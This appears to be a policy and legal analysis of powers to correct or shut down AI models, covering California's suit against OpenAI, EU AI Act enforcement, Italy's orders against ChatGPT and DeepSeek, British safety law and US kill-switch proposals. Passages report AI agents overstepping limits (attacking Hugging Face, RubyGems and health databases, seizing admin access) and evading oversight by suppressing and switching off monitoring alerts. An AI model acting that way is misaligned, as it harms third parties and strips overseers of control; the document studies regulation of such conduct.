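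The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records, and that they gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

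These are allegations, and some details are in dispute. The state says OpenAI claims it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI reported that its staff discovered the link to Hugging Face themselves. A trial could settle the question with server logs and sworn testimony.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the maximum penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI.

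The claim about misleading statements could cost OpenAI far more, because California courts have often counted violations by the number of misleading communications or the number of people who received them. In 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI may therefore face more financial risk from its public statements about its testing than from its agents' actions.

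OpenAI has replied that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. But Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

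OpenAI's improvements could also help it in court. A California judge will not normally issue an injunction over past conduct that is unlikely to recur, and OpenAI can point to the monitoring it has made compulsory since July. Bonta can respond that in October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off. A British inspector who wanted to serve an improvement notice over a past breach would also face the question of whether it was likely to recur.

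California sued about four months after OpenAI disclosed its role. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The subpoena came 71 days after the disclosure, and the suit followed 47 days later. Four months is quick for a case of this kind. The genetic testing company 23andMe confirmed a large data breach in October 2023, but California did not sue over it until May 2026. By then, the company had a new name and the sale of its customers' data was before a bankruptcy court.

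### How a judge can act before trial

A final judgment in the OpenAI case could be years away. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 and did not win at trial until 2020. A plaintiff who cannot wait can ask for a temporary restraining order, which lasts for days or weeks, and then for a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the end of the trial.

The first stage can move quickly. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe wanted OpenAI to cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT, which he had allegedly used to produce fake psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. According to her lawyers' request to the court, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), a criminal court ordered the man's release on 8 April. Her lawyers notified OpenAI and filed suit on 9 April, applied for a temporary restraining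 order on 10 April, and had a hearing scheduled for 13 April.

To get a restraining order on short notice, a plaintiff needs a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of an immediate danger, irreparable harm or another legally recognised ground. Doe could describe the threats herself. An attorney general who had heard rumours about OpenAI's test run in late June would have had nobody to sign a statement unless an employee came forward, whereas a British inspector could have entered the premises and investigated.

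The judge then weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but the plaintiff must have some chance of winning. The plaintiff doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen, since a threat is enough. Federal courts apply a stricter test. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), they have required a plaintiff to show that success and irreparable harm are both likely, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order is in the public interest.

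Judge Richard Posner turned this kind of weighing into a formula in a federal case in 1986. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H₁ is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants the order. Like Hand's formula, it is only a guide. Suppose that taking a model offline for 20 days would cost its developer $200 million. If the state has a 60% chance of winning, the order is justified when it would prevent more than about $133 million of harm. If the state has only a 20% chance, the figure rises to $800 million. But if the state asks only for better monitoring, at a cost of $1 million, then even with a 20% chance of winning it has to show just over $4 million of harm. A modest request is therefore much easier to win than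 a shutdown.

Public officials have a further advantage in California. If an official is enforcing a law that expressly allows injunctions, as the Unfair Competition Law does, and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The California Supreme Court set out this rule in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm from the order. An AI developer could probably show this if ordered to shut down, but probably not if ordered to monitor its tests.

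If a judge issues a restraining order without notice to the other side, California requires a hearing on the preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 if there is a good reason. In federal court, such an order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Plaintiffs who seek a preliminary injunction without first getting a restraining order often wait much longer. In 2020, California obtained an injunction forbidding Uber and Lyft from treating their drivers as independent contractors 97 days after filing suit. An appeal court suspended the injunction within days, and voters changed the law before the injunction could take effect.

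The state's case against MV Realty took even longer. The company had paid homeowners cash for the exclusive right to sell their homes at any time in the next 40 years, and had registered liens, or legal claims, against the properties to hold the owners to the deal. The office describes the case in a list of press releases headed *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement, Consumer Relief with Mortgage Servicer* (2026). The state and two county prosecutors sued in December 2023 and won a preliminary injunction in September 2024 that required MV Realty to terminate the liens. An appeal court upheld the injunction in December 2025. The settlement of May 2026 still required the company to terminate all its liens, which suggests that it had not finished doing so.

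The law may explain the delay. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that orders a company to do something, but not one that forbids it to do something. So a Californian developer could delay an order to install monitoring by appealing, while an order not to run a particular model would normally stay in force during the appeal. Similarly, in Britain an appeal suspends an improvement notice but not normally a prohibition notice.

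### Whether a suit is all or nothing

A judge in a civil suit has options between shutting the company down and letting it carry on as before. The Unfair Competition Law allows a judge to make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the unlawful practice. The MV Realty injunction dealt with the liens, and Doe asked OpenAI to block one user, preserve his chat logs and warn anyone he had threatened. In the state's case, a judge could order OpenAI to run its monitors on every cyber evaluation and have an outside expert report on whether they work, which would be very close in substance to an improvement notice.

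On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies "must be stopped" because they have no reliable way to control their systems. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They have a harder task than Bonta, because a private plaintiff can sue under this law only after losing money or property to the challenged practice. California judges may also refuse to issue an injunction that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, as a freeze on frontier AI would.

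A suit can also change a company's behaviour before any judge rules. On the day Doe's lawyers told OpenAI they were going to court, it agreed to suspend the man's account. Her lawyers say that she had sent the company a formal complaint about him five months earlier, and that it called the complaint "extremely serious and troubling" but she saw no action afterwards. OpenAI said it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI did not agree to warn other possible victims or hand over the logs.

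Pressure from an attorney general can work in a similar way, though perhaps less lastingly. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that in September 2025, after parents had sued over a teenager's suicide, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response and thought the company was working urgently to make ChatGPT safer. By November 2026, at least eight states, including Florida, were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

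"All or nothing" does fit the period before a ruling. An attorney general can write letters, as a coalition including the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office did after the July incident, and can demand documents. If the company delays, the next step is a lawsuit. No step in between obliges the company to fix anything, so the middle of the enforcement pyramid is missing. A threat to sue partly fills the gap, but it is weaker against a company whose lawyers know how long a suit takes.

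A civil suit also requires a violation of some law, or at least a practice that a judge would call unfair. A suit can target a company that is only proposing to do something unlawful, but an inspector with powers like those in section 22 of the 1974 Act needs only a risk of serious injury. The difference matters when nobody foresaw the danger. If a developer has told the truth about a model, followed its own framework and taken reasonable care, and testing then shows that the model can help people make a biological weapon, an attorney general may struggle to name a law the developer has broken.

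The judge in a civil suit is usually a generalist. Under the Unfair Competition Law a judge decides without a jury, and a San Francisco judge who hears the OpenAI case may have spent the previous month on leases and contracts. Judges can appoint experts, and generalists can learn, as the employment tribunal in the MWH case did, but the model in question may be obsolete by the time they have learned enough.

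A late suit can be useful when agencies have already acted, as at the Chiquita Canyon landfill near Los Angeles. Since at least May 2022, a chemical reaction has been heating the waste there and producing toxic fumes and millions of gallons of contaminated liquid. By the time California's attorney general sued in October 2026, the affected area had grown from 20 acres to at least 90. Other agencies had already taken administrative and court action, according to the office's environmental press releases, headed *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Revised Attempt to Eliminate Climate Pollution* (2026). The landfill had stopped accepting waste in January 2025, after it failed to get a permit from the regional water board. The suit adds claims for penalties, profits and a clean-up fund. No agency had comparable powers over OpenAI, so the suit against it cannot build on earlier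 agency action.

### What suits do better than notices

A lawsuit brings facts into the open. California's complaint revealed that OpenAI had admitted 80 incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27. If the case continues, the state can question staff under oath and demand internal messages, and a company that refuses will have to explain itself to a judge. HSE publishes its notices, but its register entries contain little about how a company came to break the law. A settlement can cut a lawsuit short, however, as when MV Realty settled two weeks before its trial was due to begin.

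Private plaintiffs can sue even when officials prefer not to. The advocacy groups that sued in November are trying to play roughly the role that Ayres and Braithwaite gave to a third party. They cannot do so under SB 53 itself, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

Courts can also compensate victims, which notices cannot do. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve private suits that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, some of them over deaths. The prospect of paying for every injury gives a company a reason to take precautions that no inspector has thought of. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company that would go bankrupt after causing $20 billion of damage has no more to lose from causing $200 billion.

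Penalties can also deter if they are large enough. The $302 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson was more than all the fines British courts imposed in HSE's cases in 2024/25. A notice takes away none of the money a company made by skimping on safety, whereas California is asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations. The threat of losing those profits may be more persuasive to a company that would treat a corrective order as just another task for its engineers.

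The best argument for suing is that it protects companies from arbitrary orders. OpenAI says that California has singled it out, and it can argue this to a judge before it has to change anything. Frontier developers could afford to appeal against a notice, but they have more to fear than most firms from a politically motivated official, because their models are valuable and politicians disagree sharply about them. Bonta holds elected office, and an attorney general with a grudge could do a company a lot of harm with bad publicity and subpoenas, but could not switch off its model without first persuading a judge.

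## Powers already in force to correct or withdraw an AI model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to take a model off the market without asking a judge first. It has had this power since 2 August 2026 under the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. National data protection authorities can do something similar under an older law, and Italy's has acted against ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Britain has no such power written specifically for AI, so an official there would have to use the 1974 Act or data protection law.

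### The steps in the EU AI Act

The Act calls frontier models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

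The AI Office would normally start by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a misleading answer.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the answers are not enough or there is a systemic risk to investigate. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can get access to a model's source code, its weights, the computers that host it and anything else that the developer's own staff can reach.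 The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. But neither article gives officials the right to enter the developer's premises, which British inspectors have, so they have to ask to see the model and may not know when to ask.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with certain duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are in effect orders, since the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. A request to comply or mitigate is the EU's nearest equivalent to an improvement notice, while a request to restrict, withdraw or recall is closer to a prohibition notice.

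The Commission's power to demand compliance covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties of frontier developers. To order a safety improvement, the Commission must therefore use its power to require mitigation, which it can do only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A British inspector needs only a reasoned opinion that someone is breaking the law. Oddly, the Commission can order a model's withdrawal without that evaluation and finding, subject only to the general requirement that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". It would be unwise to use withdrawal to avoid the conditions for mitigation, because a court would want to know why it had skipped the milder measure.

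For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act has a procedure closer to an improvement notice. The European Commission's *Article 83* describes how a national authority that finds a formal failing, such as missing documentation, gives the company a deadline to correct it. If the company does not correct it in time, the authority restricts or withdraws the system. This procedure does not cover general-purpose models, and the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

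Before any of these steps, the AI Office may invite the developer to a structured dialogue. If a frontier developer offers there to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. The arrangement also resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. In the MWH case, the inspector chose the wrong remedy. A binding commitment avoids that problem because the remedy comes from the developer, which knows its own systems better than an official does. However, the developer may offer something easy. If a commitment proves ineffective or the developer breaks it, the Commission can reopen the case.

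### Fines, emergencies and appeals

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion, thousands of times California's $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy if the developer has refused an order. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but does not set a rate for them. Disobeying an order is not a crime, so nobody at the developer risks prison as Kinsley Eze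 did.

The implementing regulation contains the closest thing in EU law to an immediate prohibition notice. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It need not complete an evaluation first, but it must make a prima facie finding (one based on first appearances) that the developer has infringed the Act. The Commission therefore could not use this power against a developer that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model. Section 22 would cover that developer if British safety law applied and the model endangered people's safety.

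It is also unclear whether the Commission was entitled to give itself this power. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft, but the Commission kept the power. The association argued that an implementing regulation cannot go further than the Act it implements, and that the Act allows such measures against AI systems but not against general-purpose models. It also said that developers would have no right to be heard and that a ban could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

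The objection that the regulation goes beyond the Act is serious. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that let it make detailed rules for evaluations and for fines, and neither mentions emergency bans. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the regulation only adds a faster procedure. The complaint about the right to be heard is weaker, because a court could apply existing procedural rights to emergency orders too. Under the Act's preamble, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, developers should have the procedural rights in an existing EU law on product safety. Until a court decides, any developer that receives an emergency order has a good reason to challenge it.

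Challenging the order in court would not suspend it unless the court decided otherwise, under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016). *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, describes suspension as an exception with strict conditions, although judges have recently interpreted them more flexibly. The same rule applies to corrective orders and stop orders. A developer therefore could not delay installing a monitor just by appealing, as it could with a British improvement notice.

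The developer also has more to lose from a mistake. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) estimated that the EU's General Court takes about 16 to 20 months to close a case. MWH got its tribunal's decision sooner and did not have to do the training in the meantime. For a frontier developer, the early ruling on suspension would probably matter much more than the final judgment.

### What the Commission has done so far

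The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that frontier developers received additional questions about their safety duties. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall", 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Sparing companies that already talk to the regulator is consistent with responsive regulation, but the developers of the most capable models may have faced the least formal scrutiny as a result.

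On 11 September a journalist asked about the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

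There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 93 to correct or remove a model. In an article published on 2 December, Mätzler still treats the requests for information as the main sign of active enforcement. The Commission is preparing for longer cases. In *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, Rijo (2026) reported in October that, under further draft rules, any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

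Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to act. It opened proceedings within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, as Christoph points out, but fined nobody in the first year. A staff shortage may be a bigger obstacle. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission must carry out an evaluation before it can order mitigation, so a small evaluation team limits how many such orders it can make.

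### Models that are not on the market

The July attack on Hugging Face ended 20 days before the Commission's powers began. Even if it had happened later, the Commission might not have been able to stop it. The Act covers models placed on the EU market. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that it is uncertain whether the Act also covers models still in development or used only inside the company. OpenAI's internal prototype carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

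LawAI argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act and that OpenAI then had to report on the prototype's role too. That reasoning is persuasive for reporting but less so for stopping a test. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model limits its availability to customers, and the prototype had none. The Commission could perhaps have required OpenAI to mitigate the risk from Sol by changing how it tested the model, but only after an evaluation, and the attack lasted three days.

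The Commission also has to find out that something has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper. OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office. But LawAI says the company did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

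One reason may be that the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or serious harm to property, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind developers. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help as the mine safety managers in Braithwaite's account did when they spoke privately to an inspector.

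### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Commission has yet to withdraw a model, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forced ChatGPT off the Italian market in March 2023, four months after its launch. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets it temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. A chatbot cannot run without processing what its users type, so a ban on processing their data amounts to an order to stop running it.

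The Garante issued its order on 30 March, ten days after a software fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The grounds for the order were wider than that fault. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, appeared to have no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did nothing to check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. The authority's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases, and it took effect immediately. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response. It blocked access from Italy on 31 March.

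On 11 April, after meeting the company, the Garante published the conditions for lifting the ban. By 30 April OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice and choose a valid legal basis for training. It also had to let people object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT, and give them a way to have false statements about themselves corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI had to ask users in Italy to confirm their age, but had until the end of September to introduce a proper age verification system. It met enough of these conditions to restore the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

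The Garante had therefore combined a stop order with a corrective order, as British inspectors can. Its list of conditions for restarting was particularly valuable. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could start again. The Garante had to work out the conditions itself, which it did publicly in 12 days. By contrast, the US government has never published the export-control directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from all users until it had added a further safeguard.

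OpenAI changed its notices, forms and sign-up page, but it did not have to retrain the model, and it kept using the data it had already collected. The order worked quickly partly because it required changes that a company can make in a month. An authority worried about what a model might do would find it much harder to write a condition.

Some people also got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that more Italians began using tools that disguise a user's location. A few people evading a privacy ban does little harm, because the ban is meant to protect most of the public. Evasion would matter far more if the danger came from the few people determined to misuse the model.

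The fine took much longer than the corrections. In December 2024, almost 21 months after the order, the Garante announced a fine of €15 million for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, failing to report the March 2023 breach, and lacking transparency and age checks. It also told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then the practical changes had been in place for almost three years. If the Garante had fined OpenAI first and waited for the courts before asking for changes, it might have got neither the money nor the changes.

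A national authority would find this harder to repeat today. In 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each country's authority could act against it independently. It has since set up in Ireland, so the Irish authority now takes the lead. Another country's authority can still act alone in urgent cases, but only within its own territory and for at most three months.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

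The Garante tried the same approach against DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company's chatbot became popular worldwide. On 28 January it gave the two companies behind the service 20 days to say what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply completely unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered them, with immediate effect, to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted faster than it had against ChatGPT and followed the enforcement pyramid more closely, because it requested information first and imposed the ban only after the companies refused.

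The order by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, against DeepSeek achieved less than its earlier order against OpenAI. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order. People who had installed it could keep using it at first, and the website was still accessible. OpenAI had blocked Italian users itself because it wanted to keep doing business in Europe. DeepSeek denied that it was doing business there, and it had no staff or property in Italy for the Garante to act against.

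DeepSeek had also released its main model with open weights, so anyone could download it and run it without sending data to China. That removed much of the privacy problem, but it also meant that a stop order to DeepSeek could do little about the published model. CCIA Europe warns that a ban may be unworkable for open-source models. It is correct to that extent, but this is a better argument for acting before the weights are public than for having no power to act.

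### British powers over AI

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, knows more about frontier models than any other British body. It tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release, but developers give it access voluntarily. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, enter a laboratory or order a developer to change or withdraw anything. If it found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and ministers but would then have to rely on persuasion.

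Britain's data protection regulator can issue its own enforcement notices. In October 2023 it sent the social media company Snap a preliminary notice about My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, because Snap appeared not to have properly assessed the privacy risks, especially to children. This was enough to make Snap carry out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without issuing a final notice. The regulator could threaten an order only because the case concerned personal data.

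HSE can serve notices about physical danger, and nothing in the 1974 Act excludes AI. HSE has said it will regulate AI where it affects health and safety at work. It is less clear whether HSE could serve a notice on the developer of a frontier model.

The Act applies in Great Britain and, through a separate order, to some offshore work. If OpenAI was running its July test entirely from the United States, an inspector could not have stopped it, even if the agents had gone on to attack a British hospital. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. If engineers in London started a dangerous test on servers abroad, HSE could argue that the activity it wanted to stop was the engineers' own work. The argument is reasonable, but it does not seem to have come before a court.

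Section 3 applies only if the danger comes from the way an employer conducts its "undertaking", roughly its business. British courts read the word broadly. In *R v Mara* (1987), a cleaning company had left its machines at a shop and allowed the shop's staff to use them. One of the staff was electrocuted by a machine with a faulty cable while no cleaners were working. The Court of Appeal held that leaving the machines for others to use was part of the cleaning company's undertaking. On that reasoning, a developer that lets customers use its model is conducting its undertaking when they use it, and running an internal test is an even clearer case.

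The notice must also concern a risk of serious personal injury. The Act defines personal injury to include disease and any impairment of a person's physical or mental condition, so a chatbot that drove vulnerable users towards suicide or a model that helped someone spread a disease could qualify. The developer would reply that the user caused the harm. But HSE has prosecuted hospital trusts for failing to protect staff from violent patients, so an employer's duty does not necessarily exclude harm caused by someone else. HSE also does not have to wait for an injury. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possible danger was enough.

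Section 6 requires those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work to make them safe so far as is reasonably practicable, test them, and tell users about serious risks that come to light later. The Act defines such an article as plant (machinery, equipment or appliances) or a component of plant. A robot arm is covered, and the software that controls it could count as a component. A model that someone in an office uses through a website probably does not count, because English law has generally been reluctant to treat software on its own as a physical article.

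HSE therefore has a plausible but untested case for stopping a dangerous test at a London laboratory, and almost no case against a developer whose people and computers are all abroad. It would also have to defend the notice before a tribunal, and few of its inspectors could explain how a frontier model works. A notice to a British company using the model to control machinery would be much easier to defend. If a fault in the model made a warehouse robot keep swinging at staff, an inspector could ban use of the robot the same day, but the developer could go on supplying the model to other warehouses.

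## Stop orders proposed in the United States

The United States has no stop order written for AI either, so the federal government had to use an export-control directive in June 2026 to get Anthropic to withdraw two models. Since July, members of Congress, a California state agency and executives at two AI companies have proposed giving officials the power to halt a model directly. None of these proposals has become law.

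### California's two kinds of order

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that included a "kill switch". He revived the idea in an executive order in September 2026, after the summer's incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state's Government Operations Agency then wrote a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the recommendations on 18 November. They include safety standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage of a model's life, and a power to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

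The agency recommends that shutdown orders take effect at once and remain in force while a court reviews them, but that companies be able to contest any other corrective order before it becomes binding.

The 1974 Act divides its notices in almost the same way, since an appeal suspends an improvement notice but not normally a prohibition notice. Routine cases could differ. An improvement notice becomes binding unless the firm appeals, so most firms comply. If California held a hearing before every corrective order, even companies that didn't object would have to wait for one.

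The British and Californian powers differ more in what triggers them. A British inspector can serve a prohibition notice on a firm that is cooperating fully, or even on one that has already stopped work, as Railtrack had. California's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That makes it a last resort, near the top of the enforcement pyramid, whereas an inspector can start with a prohibition notice.

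Requiring a refusal protects companies that behave well, but it would have made the power useless in July 2026, because OpenAI never refused to contain its agents. It did not know what they were doing, and it shut the model down itself once it found out. A company could also say that it was dealing with the problem, as OpenAI could have said on 5 July while it patched its software service. Officials would then have to decide whether an inadequate repair counts as a refusal. Legislators could avoid this difficulty by letting officials act whenever a company has not removed the danger, whether or not it has refused to.

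Legislators will also need to decide what evidence the reviewing court may consider. American courts reviewing an official's decision often consider only the evidence the official had. In *Chevron*, the UK Supreme Court allowed later evidence too. California's shutdown order would raise the same question if a better test later showed that the model was harmless. British courts took three years to settle the point after the Court of Appeal's decision in *Rotary*, and California could avoid a similar delay by adding a sentence to the statute.

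### The risk containment protocol

A shutdown order works only if the developer can carry it out. The agency therefore wants each company to have a risk containment protocol, a plan for containing its models and shutting them down if necessary. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can do this.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a demonstration should include a drill in which staff have to find every running copy of a model. The company found and shut down a last copy of the model family on 29 July, ten days after the alert that led it to stop the evaluation. Such a drill might have exposed that gap earlier.

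An independent party would have to verify the protocol. California enacted two laws in 2026 that could supply the verifiers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The agency's report recommends licensing the verification organisations and revoking the licence of any that lacks independence or technical skill.

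Independence will probably be the harder of the two to secure. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. The researchers who investigated the July incident had admitted a similar worry. The report suggests state officials could assign auditors to companies, so companies could not pick a lenient one or drop a strict one. The companies would still pay the auditors' fees, however.

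The protocol resembles the safety case that an offshore operator must submit to HSE, except that private organisations would probably do most of the checking. If a developer failed its shutdown drill, the state could order it to fix the procedure by a set date without proving that any model was dangerous. This power is probably the most useful part of the California proposals, because officials could use it often and long before an emergency.

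California's legislature could take up the recommendations as early as 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a much more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. It would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

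The revenue test leaves out a new company that has trained a very capable model but not yet sold much access to it. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to update these definitions every year, so officials could cover such companies without new legislation.

Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. When the department writes the rules, it must consider a graduated set of responses that match the severity and urgency of the risk:

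- slowing the model down, or limiting users' access or the computing power available to it
- disabling one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The last of these matters because hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on a model. British inspectors can defer a prohibition notice for a similar reason.

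Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto it. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks from attack. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending a single account to a full shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check this, by inspecting the company's premises if necessary.

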